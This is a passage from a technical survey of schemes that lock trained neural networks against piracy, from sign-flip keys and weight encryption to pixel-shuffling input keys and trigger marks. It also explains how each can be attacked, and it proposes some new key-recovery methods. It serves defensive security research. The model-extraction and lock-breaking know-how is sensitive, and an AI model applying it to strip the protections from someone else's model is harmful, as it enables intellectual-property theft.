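The large term for the target neuron appears only on its active side. The attacker steps in both directions from a critical point and treats the side where the score changes more as the active one. The other terms sometimes combine to give the wrong answer, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points and uses the majority result. The method gradually becomes less reliable as earlier layers restrict the possible steps, whereas the equations stop working abruptly.

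Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. About 200 critical points per neuron were enough in most layers, and they used other methods for the first and last. They recovered all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The older approach would have had to try $2^{256}$ combinations in each layer. The longest lock that Li and colleagues broke in 2024 had less than a tenth as many key bits as this network had signs.

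The experiment started from weights that were already correct up to sign. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) objects that nobody had run both stages together on such a deep network, and that the first stage, which recovers the weights up to sign, had worked only on networks of up to three layers. This is a fair criticism of the result as an attack on a remote service, but it doesn't make HPNN more secure, because the model's owner publishes the weights and the pirate can skip the first stage.

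The wiggle depends on the activation function. PReLU multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of turning them into zero. If the slope is close to 1, the two sides of a critical point look nearly the same. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) found that the wiggle failed much more often when all the slopes in a layer were above 0.9, and that correcting the errors by guessing would take exponential time. But the paper's own method needs far fewer than 200 critical points per neuron, so switching to PReLU would be a weak defence. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no critical points, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues exclude them. An attacker can still train the key, because training works with any activation function that has usable gradients. In the *LLA* experiments, Li and colleagues used training to recover every bit of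 a sign-flip lock on one Llama-based language model.

### Devices that give coarse answers

These attacks also need precise answers. Li assumes the network uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and leaves open how well the attack works at lower precision. This is a serious gap because many accelerators use 8-bit numbers. If the device rounds heavily, a small step may not change the score, while a larger one may cross the zero lines of other neurons. A device that accepts only ordinary images causes a similar problem, since a critical point will usually lie between two possible pixel values. Rounding and input limits should affect key training less, because it compares outputs on random inputs and needs no tiny steps.

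The owner could also make the device return only the name of the winning class. That hides the scores, but the attacker can still move between a picture of one class and a picture of another until the label changes, which gives an input where the two classes tie. Such inputs form the decision boundary, which consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle wherever the boundary crosses a neuron's zero line.

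In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover signs from the two pieces that meet at such a crossing. Each piece has a normal, a vector at right angles to it that reflects how the inputs affect the difference between the two scores. The normal is longer on average on the neuron's active side, because there it includes the neuron's own contribution. A single crossing gives only weak evidence, indicating the right sign about 69% of the time in their tests, so they used 200 crossings per neuron and then solved equations for the signs that remained uncertain. As in the relaxed step method, they simplified these equations by leaving out neurons that were almost certainly inactive.

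The researchers recovered all 320 signs of a network for handwritten digits and all 512 signs of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers. They assumed that the attacker knows the earlier layers and the current layer's weights up to sign, as a pirate attacking HPNN would. The digit network took about 440 million queries, or about five days on a device that answers 1,000 queries a second. For the CIFAR-10 network, they computed the normals from the weights and estimated that a real attack would take about 2.3 billion queries.

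In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recover the signs from the crossings they have already collected, without further queries. They compare how closely each of the two normals lines up with the neuron's weights, and take the side where this alignment varies more to be the active one. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, they found 506 of 510 signs in the last four hidden layers, excluding neurons that were always or never active. They also used labels alone to extract small trained networks with 16 neurons per layer and up to six hidden layers. The copies gave the same label as the original on over 98% of random inputs.

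Hiding the scores therefore makes the attack on a sign-flip lock much slower but doesn't prevent it. Limiting the number of queries would slow it further, if the owner can enforce the limit on the pirate's device.

### Variants of the lock

Li and colleagues claim that their attack can be adapted to every form of neural network logic locking they can foresee. They consider keys that apply another arithmetic operation, keys that change a single weight or bias, and keys in convolutional or pooling layers. All twelve experiments used sign flips, so only argument supports the wider claim.

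The argument is convincing for a single weight or bias. Suppose a key bit sets the bias in the one-neuron example to either −1 or −1.4. The critical point is then at 0.5 or 0.7, and the attacker only has to see where the device's score bends. This is easier than breaking HPNN, because the key bit moves the neuron's zero line. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional locks are also weaker, since each key bit affects only part of the picture and the attacker can deal with the parts separately.

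A key bit that multiplies a neuron's sum is harder to recover. Doubling the sum changes neither the zero line nor which side of it is active, so the step test as described can't tell the two settings apart. Li and colleagues move the factor into the next layer, which is possible because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and look at the zero lines there. But in a fully connected network, each of those lines depends on all the locked neurons before it, and with 64 of them there are too many combinations to try. However, each observed point on such a line gives a linear equation in the unknown factors, so a few dozen well-chosen points should be enough to solve for them. The lock would probably fail, though the attack needs a step that the paper doesn't spell out.

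The same group later questioned how widely the claim applies. In *LLA*, where the key shuffles neurons, Li and colleagues argue that geometric attacks don't work on layers wider than the network's earlier ones. That is true of attacks that must solve the equations isolating a neuron, but the neuron wiggle doesn't need a solution.

The argument also doesn't cover a lock on many weights at once. If each of a neuron's 1,000 weights has its own key bit, the neuron has $2^{1000}$ possible zero lines, too many for the attacker to test one by one. If the owner encrypts all the weights, the attacker can't compute any zero lines from the file and would have to extract the network from the device's answers, which takes far more queries. Li and colleagues note that the best implementation they knew of needed over two million queries to reconstruct part of a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons, compared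 with 444 to find 128 signs when the weights are public.

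## Encrypting or altering the trained weights

Deep-Lock encrypts every weight of an already trained network, so the file no longer contains the numbers a pirate needs to compute critical points. Other schemes move the unchanged values to different places in the network, or alter only a few hundred weights out of millions.

### One byte of Deep-Lock

Alam and colleagues start from a single master key. A key schedule, which is a fixed procedure for stretching a short key into a long one, produces a separate key $k$ for each weight $w$. The owner then stores

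$$c = \mathrm{Sbox}[w \oplus k]$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR, applied bit by bit, and the S-box is a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with a different one. Both the S-box and the key schedule come from AES. To answer a query, the device reverses the two steps:

$$w = \mathrm{Sbox}^{-1}[c] \oplus k$$

*NN-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2022) is the journal version of the scheme.

If a weight byte is 3E and the key byte is 6D in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits, their binary forms are 0011 1110 and 0110 1101. Their XOR is 0101 0011, or 53. The AES table replaces 53 with ED, which goes into the file. A licensed device looks up ED in the reverse table to get 53, then applies XOR with 6D to recover 3E.

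The S-box adds almost no secrecy because its table is public. A pirate can use the table to turn ED back into 53, which is just the weight XORed with the key. If the pirate guesses a key byte that is wrong only in its last bit, the result is 3F instead of 3E, or 63 instead of 62 for a weight stored as a signed 8-bit integer. An error in the first bit does more damage, giving BE, or −66, but still changes only one bit of the weight. AES avoids this weakness by mixing in more of the key after its last S-box, so an attacker can't reverse that S-box without the key. Deep-Lock has no such step, so its secrecy depends on the key schedule.

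With a random wrong master key, about half the bits of each weight are wrong, so the weights are close to random numbers. This is why the three image classifiers did no better than guessing on average under 100 wrong keys. A wrong key is also much less likely to leave the network working by chance than with sign flips, which left ResNet almost unharmed.

This requires the device to do a table lookup and an XOR for each weight at every query, besides producing the keys. The relative overhead depends on the layer. Each decrypted weight is used in 1,024 multiplications if a filter slides over 32 × 32 positions, but in only one in a fully connected layer, so most of the slowdown should occur in fully connected layers.

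### What known weights would reveal

AES does not rely on its key schedule to hide one part of the long key from someone who knows another part. The schedule splits a 128-bit master key into four words of four bytes each, $W_0$ to $W_3$, and computes each later word as

$$W_i = W_{i-4} \oplus W_{i-1}$$

For every fourth word, it first passes $W_{i-1}$ through a public function $g$. Anyone who knows four consecutive words can run this forwards or backwards. From $W_4$ to $W_7$, for example, a pirate gets

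$$W_3 = W_7 \oplus W_6, \quad W_2 = W_6 \oplus W_5, \quad W_1 = W_5 \oplus W_4, \quad W_0 = W_4 \oplus g(W_3)$$

and these four words are the master key.

An attacker who knows a weight $w$ and its encrypted value $c$ can compute the key byte used to encrypt it, $k = \mathrm{Sbox}^{-1}[c] \oplus w$. If Deep-Lock continues the AES key schedule unchanged beyond the 176 bytes that AES uses, sixteen known bytes in a row would reveal the master key and therefore the whole model. This is an inference from the published algorithm, not a published attack.

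The pirate might know some weights because the owner started from a public model and left its early layers unchanged. Pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero to save memory, would also help the pirate. If 90% of the weights are zero and the zeros fall at random, any sixteen bytes in a row are all zero with a probability of $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. The pirate can pick sixteen bytes in a row, assume they are all zero, compute the master key and check whether the decrypted network works. This should take about five tries.

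The owner could prevent this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with full AES and using the results as weight keys. A known weight would then reveal only its own key, and a plain XOR would be enough, with no S-box. But using the same keys for two models would be unsafe, because the pirate could XOR the two encrypted files to cancel the keys and, if one of the models is public, recover the other.

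A one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, also keeps known weights from revealing others if the owner uses it only once. SCCH (2024), an Austrian software research centre, built a prototype of this kind with industrial partners. The prototype encrypts only the weights at selected nodes to save time, and the model's accuracy falls significantly on a cloned machine. SCCH considers attacks with known weights possible but unlikely to succeed, and regards fine-tuning as a major threat to partly encrypted models.

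A pirate who knows no weights has to search for the key. A genetic algorithm, which scores candidate keys on labelled examples and recombines the best ones, makes progress only if a nearly correct key scores better than a random one. A nearly correct master key for Deep-Lock does not, because the key schedule spreads a single wrong bit over nearly all the weight keys within a few hundred bytes. The pirate could instead search for the separate weight keys, where each correct bit helps a little, but that amounts to searching for the weights themselves, which ordinary training does far better.

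### Moving weights instead of changing them

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Chaotic Weights*, leave every value as it is and scramble the positions. They arrange the filters of a layer in a grid, with one row for each input channel and one column for each output channel. A fully connected layer works the same way, with single weights in place of filters. They then apply Arnold's cat map, a rule from the 1960s for scrambling pictures, to a square of $S \times S$ positions:

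$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}^{\tau} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix} \pmod S$$

If $S$ is 4, $\tau$ is 1, and rows and columns are counted from 0, the filter at row 0, column 2 moves to row 0 + 2 = 2 and column 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, which wraps round to column 0. The key lists the scrambled layers with the values of $\tau$ and $S$ for each. The device unscrambles a layer just before running it and scrambles it again afterwards.

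Scrambling one layer is often enough to ruin a network's accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that scrambling any one of nine of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers reduced its accuracy on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, from about 70.5% to 1% or less. Scrambling the first layer lowered accuracy by only 1.23 points, but that layer has just three input channels, so the square covers only 3 × 3 positions. The size of the square also matters in deep layers. ResNet-18 fell from 69.76% to 0.2% when the square covered all 512 × 512 positions of one layer, but only to 61.5% when it covered a quarter of them. VGG-16 normally processed 212 pictures a second, and this fell to between 208 and 104 depending on the key.

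Lin and colleagues estimate that a supercomputer would take about 21 million years to find the key to a 13-layer network by brute force, at one second per try. Their calculation uses the square of both the number of input channels and the number of output channels, although the key has only one $S$ for each layer. It also doesn't account for the well-known fact that the cat map returns every position to its starting point after at most $3S$ repetitions. When $S$ is 4, this takes only three repetitions, so $\tau$ has three distinct values, one of which leaves every position unchanged.

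For VGG-16 with one scrambled layer, these limits leave at most about 2.3 million keys. Trying them all at one second each would take 27 days. The pirate can easily tell 70% accuracy from 1% with a hundred labelled pictures, so the search doesn't need a supercomputer. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured on a single graphics card, it would take less than two weeks.

Scrambling several layers multiplies the number of possible keys, but a pirate may be able to work out the key one layer at a time. In one test on GoogLeNet, accuracy was 38.27% with one layer scrambled, 4.76% with two and 0.58% with three. A pirate who unscrambled one of three layers would therefore probably see accuracy rise from about half a percent to several percent, and could then move on to the next layer. Lin and colleagues fixed the matrix for speed, but the general form of their scheme allows it to vary, and owners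 could use this to enlarge the key.

Many networks, including ResNet, also contain clues that a pirate can use without labelled pictures. Their batch normalisation steps store the average and spread of each filter's output during training and use them to rescale later outputs. If the lock leaves these values in place, the pirate can run some ordinary pictures through a layer and see which arrangement of filters reproduces the stored values.

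*Attack on a PUF-based Secure* (2025) targets a lock that uses a key from a PUF to swap columns of a binary network's weights, and also transforms the network's batch normalisation parameters. On handwritten digits, accuracy without the key was 52.96%, compared with 96.04% for the original. The attack uses accuracy as feedback to recover what the lock hides, and a locked model that still gets half its answers right gives the attacker plenty of feedback. The attack works with any type of memory.

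Lin and colleagues dismiss attacks that use known weights because the pirate has only the scrambled file. This is reasonable for a network the owner trained from scratch. But if the owner fine-tuned a public model, most weights will have changed only slightly, and the pirate can match each scrambled filter to the most similar public one.

### Swaps that keep the answers plausible

Goldstein and colleagues use a simpler rearrangement. For each layer, the owner lists pairs of filters, rows or columns, and each key bit determines whether one pair is swapped. All layers share one key, and the lists can be public. The chip makes the swaps as it loads the weights. This requires no retraining, so the owner can quickly prepare a differently locked copy for each customer.

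Their stealth mode is meant to avoid a giveaway they noticed in HPNN. Running an HPNN network on handwritten digits without the key strongly distorted how often it chose each digit. Swapping rows or columns distorts these frequencies less than swapping filters, but it also reduces accuracy less. With a 128-bit key, it reduced accuracy by up to 10%. Filter swaps under a 32-bit key reduced accuracy by 21.68% on AlexNet and 16.96% on ResNet18, much less than on ResNet50.

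Even if the locked model gives a plausible mix of answers, a thief can detect the lock by testing the model on labelled pictures and comparing its accuracy with the figure the owner advertises.

Goldstein and colleagues report that the lock withstood brute force and a genetic algorithm. But the design seems vulnerable to a gradual search. The pirate knows the list of pairs, and each correct key bit puts one pair right in every layer. If 32 bits lower ResNet18's accuracy by about 17 points, a typical bit should account for about half a point. The pirate can detect that difference by comparing the bit's two settings on a few thousand labelled pictures. Swaps may interact so that correcting one doesn't help while many others are wrong, as on ResNet50. Trying one bit at a time would be a useful test, because a genetic algorithm can fail for reasons that have little to do with the lock.

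### Altering a few hundred weights

Small phones and sensors may not have enough protected memory for a whole model. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual limit for protected programs at about 10 megabytes. The method therefore alters very few weights and keeps only the corrections in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that other software can't read. The rest of the network runs in ordinary memory, and the protected area corrects the output errors that the altered weights cause.

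They look for changes that raise the network's loss as much as possible, with a penalty for each altered weight. The changes must meet two conditions:

$$|w - c| \leq \varepsilon, \qquad 0.95\,w_{\min} \leq w + \Delta w \leq 0.95\,w_{\max}$$

The first condition allows changes only to weights that start very close to a chosen value $c$. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $c$ was −0.0012 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.00008. Because the original values are so close to $c$, the protected area can restore every altered weight to $c$ instead of storing each original value. For 300 altered weights, it stores 300 positions and one number. The second condition keeps the new values inside the network's original range, so they don't stand out.

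A second program learns by trial and error which filters to alter, and gets a reward when accuracy falls. Choosing filters at random required altering 26% to 125% more weights to lower accuracy by the same amount. The table shows results for four of the nine networks tested. Its last column shows the results of altering the same number of weights at random positions.

| Network and dataset | Weights altered | Share of all weights | Original accuracy | Locked accuracy | Random positions |
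|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, Fashion-MNIST | 313 | 0.001% | 93.73% | 10.00% | 92.90% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 275 | 0.002% | 93.07% | 10.00% | 91.35% |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 835 | 0.037% | 93.91% | 10.48% | 78.18% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 96 | 0.034% | 68.28% | 1.31% | 56.35% |

With the corrections, every network regained its original accuracy to within 0.01 points.

An altered weight affects every picture, and in an image network it acts at every position the filter visits. The locked multipliers, by contrast, gave wrong products only occasionally, which did no harm. If ordinary weights are around 0.01, one changed from almost zero to 0.5 can outweigh dozens of others and badly distort the whole signal passed to the next layer.

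*AdvParams* (2021) makes even fewer changes, altering as few as 23 parameters in directions that increase the network's errors. Accuracy without the key fell by 80.65 points on Fashion-MNIST, 81.16 on CIFAR-10 and 87.91 on a set of German traffic signs.

### Whether altered weights stand out

With so few changes, the pirate mainly needs to find the altered weights. NNSplitter only alters weights that started close to $c$, so the pirate can roughly restore them by setting them to $c$. The owner computes $c$ by averaging the layers' median weights, and altering 275 of 11 million weights hardly changes those medians, so the pirate can estimate $c$ from the locked file, or perhaps just use zero. There are about $2^{4600}$ possible sets of 275 positions, but this offers little protection if the altered weights are visibly unusual.

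Zhou and colleagues tested one way to exploit this. They reduced every weight above a chosen limit to that limit, which affects the altered weights first because they have grown from small to large. As they lowered the limit, accuracy rose from 10% to nearly 50%, then fell when they began to damage normal weights. They count this as successful resistance, but such a rise without any training also shows that many of the altered weights are among the largest in the network.

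A pirate could improve on the attack that Zhou and colleagues tried by comparing each weight with the rest of its own layer or filter, and replacing the outliers with $c$ instead of trimming them. Their second condition, as written, refers to the range of the whole network, and so does the limit they used in the attack. But typical weights differ greatly between layers. A weight of 0.5 may be normal in the first layer and enormous in a later one where nearly all the others are below 0.05. Zhou and colleagues also argue that their method makes the changes hard to locate from gradients, but they report no experiment on this.

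Fine-tuning with 10% of the training data restored accuracy on a locked VGG-11 for CIFAR-10 to 48.75%. The changes to the weights had to be spread over many layers. Altering only the last layer lowered accuracy by less than 2%, while altering only the first layer destroyed accuracy until fine-tuning restored it. *AdvParams* reports accuracies as low as 61.66% after fine-tuning and 17.64% after pruning. The fine-tuning figure is more worrying for an owner because it is the lowest result, and other models recovered further.

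Lin and colleagues object to an earlier scheme that altered 20 weights per layer in ResNet-101, because strong changes turned the weights into outliers and weak ones left the network too accurate. *SNNGX* avoids the largest weights and spreads its changes among ordinary values. In one layer of a gesture-recognition network, it encrypted 17 of 1,152 weights and reduced accuracy to 9.1%. A pirate would face about $3 \times 10^{37}$ possible sets of 17 weights, with no outliers to suggest where to start.

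Chaotic Weights creates no outliers, because moving weights around doesn't change their distribution. Deep-Lock's encryption is easy to detect, because trained weights cluster around zero while the encrypted bytes are spread almost evenly over all 256 values. But detecting it doesn't help a pirate, who still has to decrypt every weight.

### A key that survives updates

Owners often retrain their models on new data after releasing them. This changes weights throughout the network, so the old corrections no longer work, and the owner has to lock the model again and send out the whole file. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* presents AdaLoc, a lock that lets the owner update the model by changing only the key.

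AdaLoc ranks the neurons or filters in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. It moves the weights of the top 5% into the key and leaves zeros in the file. To update the model, the owner trains only the weights in the key. Licensed users then receive a new key and keep using the same file.

The lock's designers acknowledge that anyone can find the missing weights by looking for zeros, so only the weights' values are secret. Without those values, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, from 81.4% to 1.2% for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and from 87.2% to 25.3% for BERT, a language model, when sorting news stories into four categories.

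The designers also derive a theorem in support of the lock. It says that zeroing a share $\alpha$ of the largest weights in each of $L$ layers multiplies the bound on the variance of the output by at most

$$(1-\alpha)^L$$

apart from terms for the biases. With $\alpha$ at 5% and 50 layers, this is about 0.08. But smaller scores don't imply worse answers. Halving all the scores of a classifier leaves the same class on top. The experiments therefore support the lock better than the theorem does.

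To test whether the locks still work after a model is updated, the researchers locked a ResNet-152 trained on handwritten digits, then adapted it to three other datasets. They compared AdaLoc with NNSplitter, AdvParams and CoreLocker, which disables influential channels. The table shows the model's accuracy without the key after the update.

| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
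| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |

The comparison overstates the rivals' weakness. Retraining a locked model repairs it, so the retrained file works for everyone, but an owner would unlock the model, retrain it and lock it again before sending it out. AdaLoc avoids the time and full download this requires, but the rivals' models would still be protected. AdaLoc's own low figures are partly a result of the test design. The pirate's file doesn't change after the update, so it still contains weights trained on digits, and even an unlocked digit classifier would be useless for sorting photographs of animals and vehicles.

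For licensed users, updating only the key worked about as well as full retraining on most image tasks. On a flower dataset, ConvNeXt-V2 reached 98.92% with the key update, compared with 97.75% after full retraining. Results on language tasks were less consistent. On tweet sentiment, DeBERTa reached 66.20% with the key update, compared with 74.50% after full retraining.

The researchers also let an attacker fine-tune the locked model with 20% of the data. At best, this brought accuracy back up to 28.3% for Fashion-MNIST, 26.6% for CIFAR-10 and 6.1% for CIFAR-100. These figures seem to understate what a capable attacker could do, since a small network trained from scratch on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures should do much better than 26.6%. One possible reason is that a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero gets no gradient from ordinary training and stays dead. An attacker can avoid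 this by first replacing the zeros with small random numbers. The designers' analysis also leaves out attackers who exploit knowledge of how AdaLoc chooses its key.

AdaLoc's key is also much larger than NNSplitter's. ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, so 5% is three million numbers, or 12 megabytes at 32 bits each. This exceeds the 10 megabytes of protected memory, though the numbers would fit at half precision. The positions of NNSplitter's 275 altered weights take up less than one kilobyte. A leaked AdaLoc key is hard to revoke. The other 95% of the file never changes, so the leaked key will still unlock the version it belongs to after the owner has moved to a new one.

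## Supplying the key with the input: scrambled images, triggers and passwords

An owner can also leave every weight readable and train the model to work only on inputs prepared with a secret key. The licensed device uses the key to prepare each image before passing it to the network. A pirate who gives the copied model an unprepared image should get a wrong answer. The network runs on any computer, and its weights don't need to be decrypted or put back in place.

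### A secret change to every picture

Chen and Wu (2018), in *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy*, took this idea from adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that people barely notice but that make a network answer wrongly. Their network instead answers correctly only after a separate module has added a faint pattern to the picture. Training rewards correct answers on altered pictures, penalises outputs close to the correct answer on unaltered ones, and keeps the pattern faint.

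In the simplest version, the owner generates one random pattern and adds it to every picture. The pattern raises or lowers each pixel by a fixed amount, or leaves it unchanged. In the second, training finds the pattern. In the third, a small network computes a different pattern for each picture.

A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels allows $3^{784}$ patterns of the simplest kind, or about $10^{374}$. But a thief who has one picture from before and after the change can find the pattern by subtracting one version from the other. Chen and Wu simulated thieves with such pairs by training a substitute module on 10%, 50% and 100% of the pairs. The third version hides more, because the thief has to learn a rule instead of a single pattern. A thief with labelled pictures may not need pairs, because they could keep the weights fixed and use gradients to look for a pattern that makes the answers right.

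Chen and Wu argue that even a small remaining gap matters because a 1% gain on the best models can count as a breakthrough, but few pirates need the best model.

### Shuffling pixels within blocks

In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) shuffle the picture instead of adding to it. They divide it into square blocks and rearrange the pixel values within each block in a secret order, which is the same for every block. The owner trains the network on shuffled pictures, and the licensed device shuffles each new picture in the same way.

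For example, a 2 × 2 block of greyscale pixels with values 10 and 20 in the top row and 30 and 40 in the bottom row becomes the list 10, 20, 30, 40. The key 3, 1, 4, 2 puts the third number first, followed by the first, the fourth and the second. The shuffled block has 30 and 10 in the top row and 40 and 20 in the bottom row.

Four numbers have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. A colour picture stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the shuffle mixes these too. A block of $M \times M$ pixels therefore has

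$$(3 \times M \times M)!$$

possible orders, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which scored 95.45% without a lock.

| Block size | Possible orders | Right key | Wrong key | Unshuffled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 479,001,600 | 94.70% | 25.84% | 34.39% |
| 4 × 4 | $1.2 \times 10^{61}$ | 92.26% | 20.01% | 27.11% |
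| 8 × 8 | $3.5 \times 10^{356}$ | 86.98% | 14.98% | 15.70% |

Larger blocks protect the model better but reduce the licensed user's accuracy more. With the two smaller block sizes, a thief who feeds in unscrambled pictures scores about three times chance, which is better than one who guesses a key. This is probably because shuffling within small blocks leaves the coarse picture intact, so that a blue sky, for example, is still blue and still at the top.

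### Why the number of orders overstates the security

Some wrong orders work almost as well as the correct one, so the number of possible orders overstates the lock's strength. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) measured how much a small mistake in the key lowers accuracy. With 4 × 4 blocks on CIFAR-10, swapping two of the 48 positions in the correct order lowered accuracy by only 1.79 points on average. With 8 × 8 blocks, a swap lowered it by 0.31 points. An attacker who is close to the correct order can therefore see which changes raise accuracy and keep making them until the order is correct.

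MaungMaung and Kiya also tried two other ways of altering the picture. One inverts the pixel values at secret positions in each block, so that 200 becomes 255 − 200 = 55, and the other encrypts the values there. Both methods use one key bit per position, so inversion has only $2^{12}$, or 4,096, keys for 2 × 2 blocks, and a thief could try them all in minutes. They concede that 2 × 2 blocks are open to brute force and recommend larger blocks or a combination of methods.

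A larger block doesn't always help, though. Inversion in 16 × 16 blocks has $2^{768}$ keys, yet on CIFAR-10 the network scored 88.27% with random wrong keys and 92.68% with the right one. This is probably because the network's filters cover a different part of the long inversion pattern at each position, so they have to learn to work with almost any pattern. Shuffling, by contrast, failed with small blocks on ImageNet, where the pictures are larger. With 2 × 2 blocks, the network still scored 46.57% on a thousand classes with wrong keys, compared with 73.00% with the right one.

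In their first paper, AprilPyone and Kiya left for future work an attack that uses the model's accuracy to improve a key. The 2021 paper includes such an attack. It starts from a random key. For each pair of positions (1,128 pairs for 4 × 4 blocks), it swaps the two entries, measures accuracy on some labelled pictures and keeps the swap if accuracy has risen. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

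| Method, 4 × 4 blocks | Right key | Random wrong keys | Key found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 92.58% | 20.23% | 25.66% |
| Inversion | 93.41% | 12.67% | 37.44% |
| Encryption | 92.29% | 18.38% | 80.97% |
| Shuffling and inversion | 92.37% | 12.11% | 14.53% |
| Shuffling and encryption | 90.71% | 12.31% | 15.04% |
| All three | 90.50% | 10.60% | 11.00% |

MaungMaung and Kiya say the encryption method fails because an encrypted pixel carries almost no information, so the network relies on the unencrypted pixels and an attacker only has to locate them. They regard the other methods as robust. They add that an attacker who doesn't know how accurate the model should be can't be sure a key is the right one. However, an attacker whose key works well doesn't need to know whether it is the right one.

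The search is too weak to support much confidence because it makes only one pass from one starting point. Against inversion it has another flaw, because swapping two key bits never changes how many of them are 1. The attack can therefore reach the correct key only if it starts from a key with the same number of ones, which a random 48-bit key has only about 8% of the time. Flipping single bits would fix this, and the researchers' figures suggest it would work well near the correct key, where one wrong bit causes a drop of 9.68 points.

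The thief also has the network's weights, but the search doesn't use them. Shuffling 48 numbers is a special case of multiplying them by a 48 × 48 matrix. The thief could put such a matrix in front of the network, keep the network's own weights fixed and train the matrix's 2,304 entries on labelled pictures. That would be a much harder test of the lock than swapping pairs.

A thief who sees one picture before and after shuffling can work out the key without searching for it. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, so each of the 48 positions in a block has a list of 64 values, one from each block. The shuffle moves whole lists, so the thief only has to match the lists in the two versions. The device therefore has to hide the shuffled picture as carefully as the key.

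These transformations began as a defence against adversarial examples. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, also from 2020, included tests against attackers who estimate the key. A later variant, *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021), shuffles the values passed between layers instead of the picture. A thief who watches only the network's input learns nothing about the key, but one who can read the device's memory can still collect the same pairs as before.

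### A mark in the corner

*Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced M-LOCK, which uses a visible mark as the key. The mark is a few bright pixels or a small pattern, usually in the bottom right corner. The owner adds it to half of the training pictures, which keep their correct labels, and gives wrong labels to the unmarked half. The trained network then classifies a picture correctly only if the picture carries the mark.

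Ren and colleagues considered building the lock from three networks: one that gives correct answers, one that gives wrong answers, and one that looks for the mark and chooses between them. They rejected this design because a thief could keep the first network and discard the other two. A single network trained on pictures with and without the mark has no separate part for correct answers that a thief could extract.

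They tried three ways of choosing the wrong labels. The table shows the results for the mark made of a few pixels. The unlocked networks scored 89.76% on CIFAR-10 and 98.21% on German traffic signs.

| Label for unmarked pictures | CIFAR-10, marked | CIFAR-10, unmarked | Signs, marked | Signs, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same class | 89.47% | 10.20% | 86.31% | 6.34% |
| The next class in order | 89.92% | 1.48% | 86.96% | 1.96% |
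| A random class | 90.41% | 8.06% | 96.29% | 49.36% |

The second method is probably the worst, even though it gives the lowest accuracy without the mark. When the mark is missing, the network has learned to output the class that follows the correct one, so a thief who notices this can shift every answer back by one and get a working classifier. Accuracy far below chance is a warning sign in any lock, because the wrong answers must then depend on the right ones.

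Random labels failed on the traffic signs, where the thief still got the right answer half the time. These labels train the network to spread its scores evenly, so a slight preference for the correct sign, carried over from the marked pictures, may give that sign the highest score. Giving every unmarked picture the same label avoids both problems, but with this mark it lowered licensed users' accuracy on the traffic signs by about 12 points.

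M-LOCK trains a model like a backdoor in reverse, so that it gives wrong answers until the trigger appears. Methods for finding backdoor triggers should therefore also help a pirate find the mark, for instance by adjusting a small patch of pixels until accuracy on labelled pictures rises. A pirate who sees a single marked picture doesn't need to run this search.

*ModelLock* (2024) tested several ordinary backdoor triggers as locks. Patterns that cover the whole image locked models effectively, as did several kinds that vary from picture to picture. But a thief who learns the type of trigger can recover it with a simple search through its possible settings. The paper recommends a text prompt as the key, partly because the owner can give each user a different one. A generative model then alters the picture according to the prompt.

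Ren and colleagues suggest hiding the mark or tying it to hardware, for example by using a scratch on a car camera's lens. *SSAT* (2024) follows the first suggestion, using a small image network to add an invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture and contains a fingerprint of the user. The locked model scored 97.67% on pictures with the trigger and 1.00% on others. The fingerprint lets the owner trace a leaked picture to a customer. However, the key is now an entire network on the customer's device, and anyone who copies it can prepare as many pictures as they like.

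Similar locks exist for models that generate images, but the survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes them as a small group of methods compared with watermarks.

### Passport layers

The next lock gives the network a secret input alongside the picture. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, designed it to settle ownership disputes. They had found that a thief can forge a second watermark for a network in under two minutes, without any training data. Both parties can then show a watermark, and a court can't tell whose came first. So they made the network's accuracy depend on the genuine proof of ownership, which they call a passport.

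Many image networks multiply each channel of a layer (the output of one filter) by a scale and add a shift. Training normally learns these two numbers and stores them in the file. A passport layer computes them from the layer's weights $W$ and two secret passports $P_\gamma$ and $P_\beta$:

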